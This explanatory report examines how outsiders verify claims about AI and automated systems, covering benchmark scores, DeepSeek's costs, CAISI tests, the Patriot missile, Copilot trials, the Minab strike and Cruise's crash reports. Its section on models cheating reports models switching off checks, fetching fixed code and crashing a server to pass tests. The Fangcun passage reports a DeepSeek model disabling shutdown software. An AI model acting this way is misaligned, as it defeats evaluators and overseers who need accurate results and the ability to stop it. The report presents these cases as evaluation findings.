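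On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new edition of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, so scores from before the revision are not directly comparable with later ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of the test.

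### When outsiders repeat the tests

The o3 dispute raises the question of whether developers routinely inflate their scores. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It compared the published score with its own result for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (percent) | Epoch's score (percent) |
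|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The published scores are 0.7 points higher than Epoch's on average, which chance could easily explain. Even Llama 4 Maverick's published score was fairly close to Epoch's. Epoch's standard error for a single model is 2 to 3 points, so the comparison would not detect an exaggeration of about 4 points. It also covers only one benchmark and models from 2023 to 2025. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch used another tester's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

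Repeating a test does not detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will produce them for every tester. ARC Prize therefore reports leading scores only on questions it has not published, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Companies might still see some of these questions when ARC Prize tests their models over the internet, so it calls one of its sets "semi-private".

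### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of simple computer games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few moves compared with human players. It needs a *harness* to play, which is software that passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with it. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game afresh. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to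 38.3 percent when the company kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material. ARC Prize responded that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with a standard harness and with one adapted to OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. The adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the standard run. OpenAI's launch page featured the 99.9 percent. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 percent on 17 November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That run also used an adapted setup, and Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent for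 the standard one.

Both scores are correct, but comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The adapted harness is closer to what OpenAI's customers use, and the standard harness is better for comparing companies. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A reader who compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent on the adapted harness would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness.

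### Models that cheat on tests

Some scores are too high because the model cheated without anyone asking it to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, used an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who published the results for CAISI in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it.

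They found two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the model finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked. When asked to fix a bug in a program, some models downloaded a newer version that already contained the fix. In *grader gaming*, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. Some models switched off the checks that would have revealed a faulty repair. In a hacking test that required models to exploit a particular weakness in a server, some instead flooded the server with requests until it crashed.

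Successful cheating accounted for at least 4.8 percent of the transcripts in that hacking test, and for at least 0.1 to 0.3 percent in each category on the other two benchmarks. These are minimums because the search may have missed cases. The lower rates barely change a score, but 4.8 points can be enough to change the order of two models. If 0.3 percent of runs involve cheating, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has only a 26 percent chance of coming across a case. Most developers publish scores without the transcripts, so outsiders cannot check the developer's own runs for cheating.

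### DeepSeek's costs, chips and data

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its main models' *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough hardware can run these models privately and test them for as long as they like, so outsiders can check DeepSeek's capability claims more thoroughly than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. But they cannot tell from the weights how much the training cost, which chips DeepSeek used or where the training data came from.

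DeepSeek's best-known cost figure comes from its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model. The company said that training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The following month, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, partly because investors compared this figure with the budgets of American companies. But DeepSeek had stated in the same report that the figure covered only the final training run. It left out earlier research and trial runs, as well as salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000 for R1, its reasoning model, but that covered only the extra training on top of V3.

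A rough calculation shows how far an outsider can check the chip time. Training a model of this type takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter (a weight the model uses for a given token) and each token of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

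DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main part of the training, which implies that each chip performed about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of an H800's maximum in a common number format, which is plausible for a large training run. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but the number of tokens comes from DeepSeek itself. If DeepSeek had actually used twice as many tokens and twice as many chip-hours as it reported, the calculation would give the same speed per chip.

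Claims about chips are just as hard to check. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports a statement by the Shenzhen city government that 1,000 Huawei chips had handled a later stage of training for a DeepSeek model. Success with Chinese chips would help Huawei and the Chinese government, which want to show that American export controls are failing. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* relies on two unnamed people for its account of what DeepSeek's chief executive told investors about future deliveries. Purchase and customs records would be better evidence, but the public cannot see them.

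In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to do this is to ask a model a very large number of questions and train another model on its answers. The American companies' account records could show who asked the questions, but those companies compete with DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot examine some of the committee's material because it is in a classified annex.

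The cost of running a DeepSeek model is much easier to establish. An outside research firm found that DeepSeek's V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Is by Far the Cheapest of Well-Known Models* (2026).

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. In its announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST said the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

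On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On its own benchmarks, CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's figures were not false, and CAISI reproduced its GPQA score to make sure that it was running the model properly. The selection of tests made the difference. These are some of CAISI's results, in percent of tasks solved:

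| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (translating software) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro almost matched the American models on the first two tests, whose questions are public, but fell well behind on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which use non-public questions. Contamination could produce this pattern. But V4 Pro also did poorly on the hacking test, which CAISI built from challenges on a public website, so it may instead be weaker at long practical tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

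To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The probability that model i solves task j is

p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability and δ<sub>j</sub> the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. The eight-month lag depends partly on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave equal weight to five fields, and more weight on mathematics or science would have made the lag shorter.

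CAISI is not a neutral tester, because its aims give it a reason to prefer low scores for Chinese models. It has been renamed CAISSI, and its official remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes assessing the systems of "adversary" countries and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Outsiders cannot repeat PortBench, because CAISI wrote it and keeps the questions secret. This prevents contamination, but it also means readers have to trust CAISI's results.

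The results are more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the scores, anyone can repeat the public tests on the same weights, and CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although the 2025 report had put DeepSeek behind on cost. In July 2026 NIST (2026) described GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as potentially harder to hijack or trick into breaking its rules than other Chinese open-weight models. V4 Pro is the latest DeepSeek model on NIST's list of evaluations, though CAISI has since tested other Chinese models, one of them with its British counterpart.

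Fangcun AI, a Chinese group whose core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing, has tested a newer DeepSeek model. It ran 34 safety tests on V4.1 Flash in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 2 percent when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. Fangcun said it took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. Unfavourable results from a Chinese group are also harder to dismiss as American rivalry. However, the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test, so it may act differently in ordinary use. Fangcun also used the model through DeepSeek's own service, so it had to trust the company to supply the right version. CAISI avoided this problem with V4 Pro by running the weights on rented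 chips.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formalised proof, which anyone can check with software, can be much stronger evidence of capability than a benchmark score. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model gets a point only if the proof-checking language Lean accepts its proof or disproof, so the benchmark needs no answer key. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent, with $300 of computing per problem. It could not have memorised the solutions, since nobody had published any.

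Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem as written, but a reader still has to check that it is the intended theorem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a machine-checked solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It proved that a fluid obeying these equations can reach infinite speed if a smooth outside force acts on it. On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, also in checkable form, that this can happen without any outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Lean can check both proofs, but a person has to read the theorems to see that only the first involves an outside force.

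A finished proof does not show how someone found it. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the two preceding months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. The agents' transcripts and the model's training data could help settle the dispute, but OpenAI holds both.

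## Governments reporting on their own automated systems

Few outsiders can order a government to hand over its records, as a government can order a company to do. An agency that reports how well its own automated systems work may also be able to classify the evidence. The US Army did both with the Patriot missile after the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot's computer tracked incoming missiles, guided interceptors towards them and could launch automatically, though it was not AI in today's sense.

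### The Patriot's falling success rate

During the war Iraq launched modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot units fired at about 44 of them, usually with two or more Patriots each. On 15 February 1991 President George H. W. Bush visited Raytheon, which made the Patriot, and announced that the Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*.

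The Army then lowered its figures several times. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a review by physicists, and Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a study for Congress, give these later claims:

| Date | Success rate claimed by the Army |
|---|---|
| March 1991 | 96 percent |
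| May 1991 | 69 percent |
| December 1991 | over 80 percent in Saudi Arabia, over 50 percent in Israel |
| April 1992 | 59 percent overall |

The last figure included Scuds that Patriots had only diverted or weakened. The Army believed that Patriots had destroyed up to 52 percent of the warheads, but had high confidence in only 25 percent, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*.

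The Army had an interest in reporting a high number because, as Hildreth notes, the Patriot's reputation helped justify budget requests for upgrades and for other missile defences. The evaluation team came from the Patriot programme office, related Army offices and Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for its analysis.

### What counted as a success

The dispute was partly about definitions. At a House hearing in April 1992, Brigadier General Robert Drolet defended Bush's figure by pointing out that the president had said "intercepted", which meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. The Army's assessment used three categories. In a *warhead kill*, the Patriot made the warhead explode or burn in the air, or turned it into a dud. In a *mission kill*, it diverted the Scud without significant damage to the defended area. The Army counted a failure if the warhead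 exploded on the ground and did significant damage.

During the war, crews relied on a "probable kill" signal from the Patriot's computer. The signal meant that the Patriot had exploded near the Scud's predicted position. But the computer would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance at which the explosion was likely to destroy a warhead.

The later assessments relied heavily on an absence of ground damage. In Davis (1992), *Operation Desert Storm*, an official of Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), told the House that this evidence was flawed. Some units had never looked for damage. A single engineer had inspected sites in Saudi Arabia, always days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled the craters and removed the debris. The engineer's draft report covered about a third of the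 Saudi engagements, but the Army cited it for all of them. One photograph of a supposedly disabled warhead showed a fuel tank. Patriot crews had also sometimes reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

An undamaged neighbourhood was weak evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead, because some warheads failed to explode on their own. One of the four duds that the Army recovered had landed in Israel before the Patriots arrived.

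After the Army revised its assessment, GAO examined the roughly 11 engagements that the Army had scored as warhead kills with high confidence. It found strong evidence for only about four of them, or 9 percent of all engagements. Strong evidence was, for example, a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it or radar data showing debris after the explosion. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) states in its subtitle that the data needed to establish the true success rate do not exist, and it does not conclude that the rate was 9 percent.

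### Theodore Postol's video analysis

Television crews had filmed many of the engagements from hotel roofs. George Lewis and Theodore Postol, two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the footage to estimate how far the Patriots had missed their targets. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) explains the method.

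The cameras took 30 frames a second. At the usual height of an interception, a Scud moved about 70 metres between frames. The Patriot's fireball stayed almost still in the air, so it served as a fixed point. In the first frame that showed a fireball, Lewis and Postol measured the gap between its centre and the Scud, and divided it by the distance the Scud moved from one frame to the next. If this ratio is N, the Patriot missed by at least

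(N − 1) × 70 metres

They have to subtract 1 because the Patriot could have exploded at any moment since the previous frame. The camera's angle makes distances along the Scud's path look shorter, but it shortens both measurements by the same proportion, so N does not change. If the Patriot exploded away from the path, it missed anyway.

Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if N was about 3 or more, meaning the Patriot missed by at least 140 metres. A Patriot had to explode within about 10 metres of a warhead to have a good chance of destroying it. In one attempt over Riyadh on 26 January 1991, N was about 9, so the Patriot missed by more than 500 metres. Lewis and Postol analysed 33 attempts in 18 engagements and found no unambiguous evidence that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead.

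Experts whom GAO interviewed rejected the method. According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), they argued that 30 frames a second was too slow, since test ranges use 120 to 250, and that one camera cannot measure a miss distance. They also suspected that the networks had spliced footage from different engagements. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos. Sullivan and colleagues examined the method and agreed that the videos could not give exact distances, but they concluded that a large enough gap on the screen still proves a miss.

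Stein and Kantelis, both Raytheon employees, and the physicist Peter Zimmerman made a more serious objection in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999). Lewis and Postol had by then scored 29 engagements, all as failures. By Stein and colleagues' count, only four verdicts depended mainly on clear misses, while 12 depended on flashes on the ground that Lewis and Postol took for exploding warheads. An intact Scud hitting the ground releases about twice as much energy from its motion as its explosive contains, so a flash might not mean that the warhead had exploded. In two of the four engagements with only clear misses, searchers had recovered Scud debris that had holes from Patriot fragments or contained pieces of a Patriot.

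These objections weaken the conclusion that the Patriot destroyed almost nothing, but the Army's early claims were still too high. Stein and colleagues accept that the Patriot failed in eight of the 29 engagements, because the Scuds in those eight caused extensive damage. Even if the Patriot had succeeded in every other engagement, its success rate would have been 36 out of 44, or 82 percent.

Israel had better evidence, because its teams inspected damage quickly after each attack. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The Israeli government has not published its studies. On the night of 25 January 1991, three Patriots fell back to earth in Tel Aviv and exploded, two of them in residential areas. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the Army blamed Scuds for the damage, but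 that an ABC cameraman had filmed the incident and an Israeli defence spokesman confirmed that Patriots had caused it.

The Army could have avoided much of the dispute by recording what the system did. Patriot units normally operated without data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that recorders would cause malfunctions. The lack of data was also dangerous. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes a software error that made tracking less accurate the longer a Patriot battery ran. Israeli data had shown some loss of accuracy two weeks before a battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers.

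Other weapons received similar praise. GAO's later review of the air war, *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), found that many claims by the Pentagon and manufacturers about stealth aircraft, Tomahawk missiles and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify.

### Two British trials of an AI office assistant

Definitions also matter in evaluations of office software. In 2025 two parts of the British government published evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts emails, summarises meetings and works inside programs such as Excel. Both trials took place between October and December 2024, but the evaluations left very different impressions.

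The Government Digital Service, which promotes technology across government, gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations. In a survey, users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Over a year of 220 working days, that comes to about 95 hours, or nearly 13 working days. The trial had no control group doing the same work without Copilot.

The Department for Business and Trade handed out 1,000 licences, about 70 percent to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Roughly 300 people agreed to let the department analyse their data. It asked users to keep diaries, interviewed some of them, and compared people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. The results depended on the task:

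- Users summarised reports faster and better, and wrote better emails, though they saved very little time on the emails.
- They made PowerPoint slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse.
- They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately.

Most users were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. The department said it had collected little data on productivity because that had not been a main aim of the evaluation.

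Both results can be true. A civil servant can draft a document 26 minutes faster and then spend the saved time correcting it or doing work that nobody measures. But the first figure is less reliable, because people have to guess how long the work would have taken without the tool, and those who like it may overestimate how much it helps. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

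Neither trial shows what current assistants can do, because the models have improved greatly since 2024. A better trial would give licences to a random selection of staff and none to the rest, then count finished work of acceptable quality, such as correctly answered letters.

### Lists of AI systems in US agencies

Nobody can test a government's AI systems without knowing which ones exist. In December 2020 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to compile yearly inventories of their AI uses and publish them where possible. The order exempts defence and national security systems.

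GAO checked the AI inventories of 23 large agencies in a December 2023 report. Three agencies said they had no AI uses to report. The other 20 listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of their inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some lacked required details, such as whether a system was already in operation, and two included software that the agencies later decided was not AI.

GAO mainly compared each entry with the government's instructions, a method that finds faulty entries more easily than missing systems. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University had looked for missing systems by comparing the first inventories with AI uses known from other sources. They found that about half of the agencies known to use AI had not published an inventory. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory left out the facial recognition that border officers used on travellers.

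A GAO review in February 2024 found a different error in the same department's inventory. The inventory listed two AI systems for cybersecurity, but officials told the auditors that one of them was not AI. The department reviewed new entries but did not check whether the systems used AI.

In July 2025 GAO reported that the AI uses listed by 11 selected agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, had risen from 32 to 282. Some of this growth may come from better reporting, but nobody can tell how much without an independent count.

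### The strike on a school in Minab

The exempted defence systems include some of the most dangerous. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of at least 123 dead children.

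The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The system lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A user can choose a weapon, order the strike and watch its effects in the same program, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

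American officials have given conflicting accounts of who was responsible. On 7 March President Trump said, without offering evidence, that Iran had done it, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the matter was under investigation. A day later Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. Israel denied any role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 24 June Trump was still saying, "I don't think it was us."

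The cause is less clear. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active Iranian missile base. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that archived pages from the school's website place it next to a military compound. Semafor's sources blamed people who had relied on old information.

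In September American media published a more detailed account from unnamed officials, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The officials said that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the military's main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the war, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. It has also said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

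Maven reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude at the time. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing the target. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). A developer may therefore be unable to report an incident involving its model because only the customer has the records.

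The Pentagon had not released the investigation's findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Investigators sent their results to Central Command in April, and an official later explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and needed further study, according to Egypt Independent. In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified version within a week. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing.

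Public evidence strongly suggests that an American missile hit the school, but almost everything known about why comes from unnamed officials. Outsiders would need the history of the target's entry in the intelligence database, the images staff looked at, and Maven's logs of what it displayed and who approved the strike. The logs could also show whether anyone used Claude. Without such records, "AI error" and "human error" are hard to separate, since a person may have trusted software to make a check it was never designed to make.

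According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said in April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that all of them were legitimate. That is about 340 targets a day. Reporters can investigate individual sites, but they cannot estimate an error rate without a list of targets to sample at random.

### Who can check a government

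Audit offices usually have the best access. GAO could read the Army's classified Patriot data, and its reports gave the public an independent judgement of evidence it could not see. But the Army's scores for individual engagements stayed secret, so Sullivan and colleagues could not compare them with the videos. GAO can recommend changes but cannot force an agency to make them, and it cannot audit data that nobody collected.

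Legislatures can hold hearings and demand documents. The Army redid its Patriot analysis after investigators from the House, which the opposition party then controlled, began asking questions. But the senators who wrote to the Pentagon about Minab belonged to the minority party, which cannot issue subpoenas on its own. Legislators may also receive classified briefings that they are not allowed to discuss in public.

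Journalists do not need a majority to investigate, and they can gather evidence that the government does not control, as economists did when they collected their own prices in Argentina. Television footage and satellite images provided such evidence about the Patriot and the Minab strike. But to learn what happened inside an agency, reporters depend on people who risk punishment for talking. Nearly all of ProPublica's sources on the strike asked for anonymity, so readers cannot judge how much those people knew or what they wanted.

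Foreign observers may have the physical evidence. Israel could inspect the Scud craters, and Iran controls the site in Minab. But Israel kept its studies secret, and Iran has an interest in making the United States look as guilty as possible. A foreign government can test a commercial AI model, as CAISI does with Chinese models, but it cannot obtain a military system such as Maven.

Courts can compel disclosure when someone has a right to sue. Britain's state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. It insisted that the software was reliable. Claimants obtained the supplier's internal records of known errors, and the High Court then ruled in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

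American courts have less power over military secrets. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed during a test of secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it revealed little about the equipment but described serious failures in the plane's maintenance.

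## Crash reports from driverless cars

The Air Force could keep its accident report secret because it controlled the evidence about the crash. Driverless cars crash on public streets, so witnesses, police and insurers often make their own records. US companies also have to report these crashes to a regulator.

### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for road safety, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It sent the order to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as Waymo's robotaxis do. It also covers *Level 2 driver assistance*, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches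 the road, as Tesla's Autopilot does.

A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. This applies even if the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The duty begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, even an unconfirmed news story.

At first companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, gives them more time and exempts some crashes:

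| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | 15th of the next month, if the car crashed alone or struck something | No report |

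Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA publishes the rest. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Some companies also misclassified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this. The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove, so the data include crash counts but not crash rates.

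### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran a robotaxi service in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

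The law firm Quinn Emanuel later examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car alone, and Cruise's managers concentrated on proving that the Nissan had hit the woman first. At 3.45 a.m. an engineer posted about the dragging on an internal channel. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day.

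Six Cruise employees met NHTSA by video link at 10.30 a.m. While preparing, they had discussed the car's second movement as the "biggest issue". They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then wait for questions. The connection failed, so NHTSA did not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1.40 p.m. An hour later it filed its one-day report, which left out the dragging. Cruise repeated this account in its ten-day report and added that there were no updates.

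Cruise also briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its permit for driverless cars. DMV officials later said they had not seen the full video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played it or tried to, but could not confirm this from computer records. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing services, asked for video on 5 October and received it two weeks later. Cruise employees said the commission had turned down an earlier offer to show it, but a CPUC staff member declared that Cruise had made no such offer on 3 October (CPUC, 2023).

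NHTSA discovered the omission when it watched the video it had requested, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The public found out on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a San Francisco politician. The DMV said it had heard about the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

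Three authorities imposed fines:

- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, the legal maximum, at $7,500 for each of 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024).
- NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 also required regular reports for two years, including the miles driven in each zip code.
- Federal prosecutors fined it $500,000 in November 2024 and agreed to drop a criminal charge if it met their conditions for three years.

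The fines came to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). The suspension hurt Cruise far more. The company halted its driverless service, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. A company deciding whether to hide a crash therefore has more reason to fear losing its permit than fines of this size.

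### False and incomplete statements

Cruise's press staff told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The staff did not know this was false when they drafted the line during the night, but they kept using it into the afternoon, by which time senior members of the team knew.

The one-day report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, and prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so the omission made the report "inaccurate and incomplete", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Some Cruise employees had thought the form covered only the collision. If the instructions had been vaguer, the omission would have been much harder to punish. The ten-day report's claim of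 "no updates" was arguably true, since Cruise had known about the dragging before it filed the first report.

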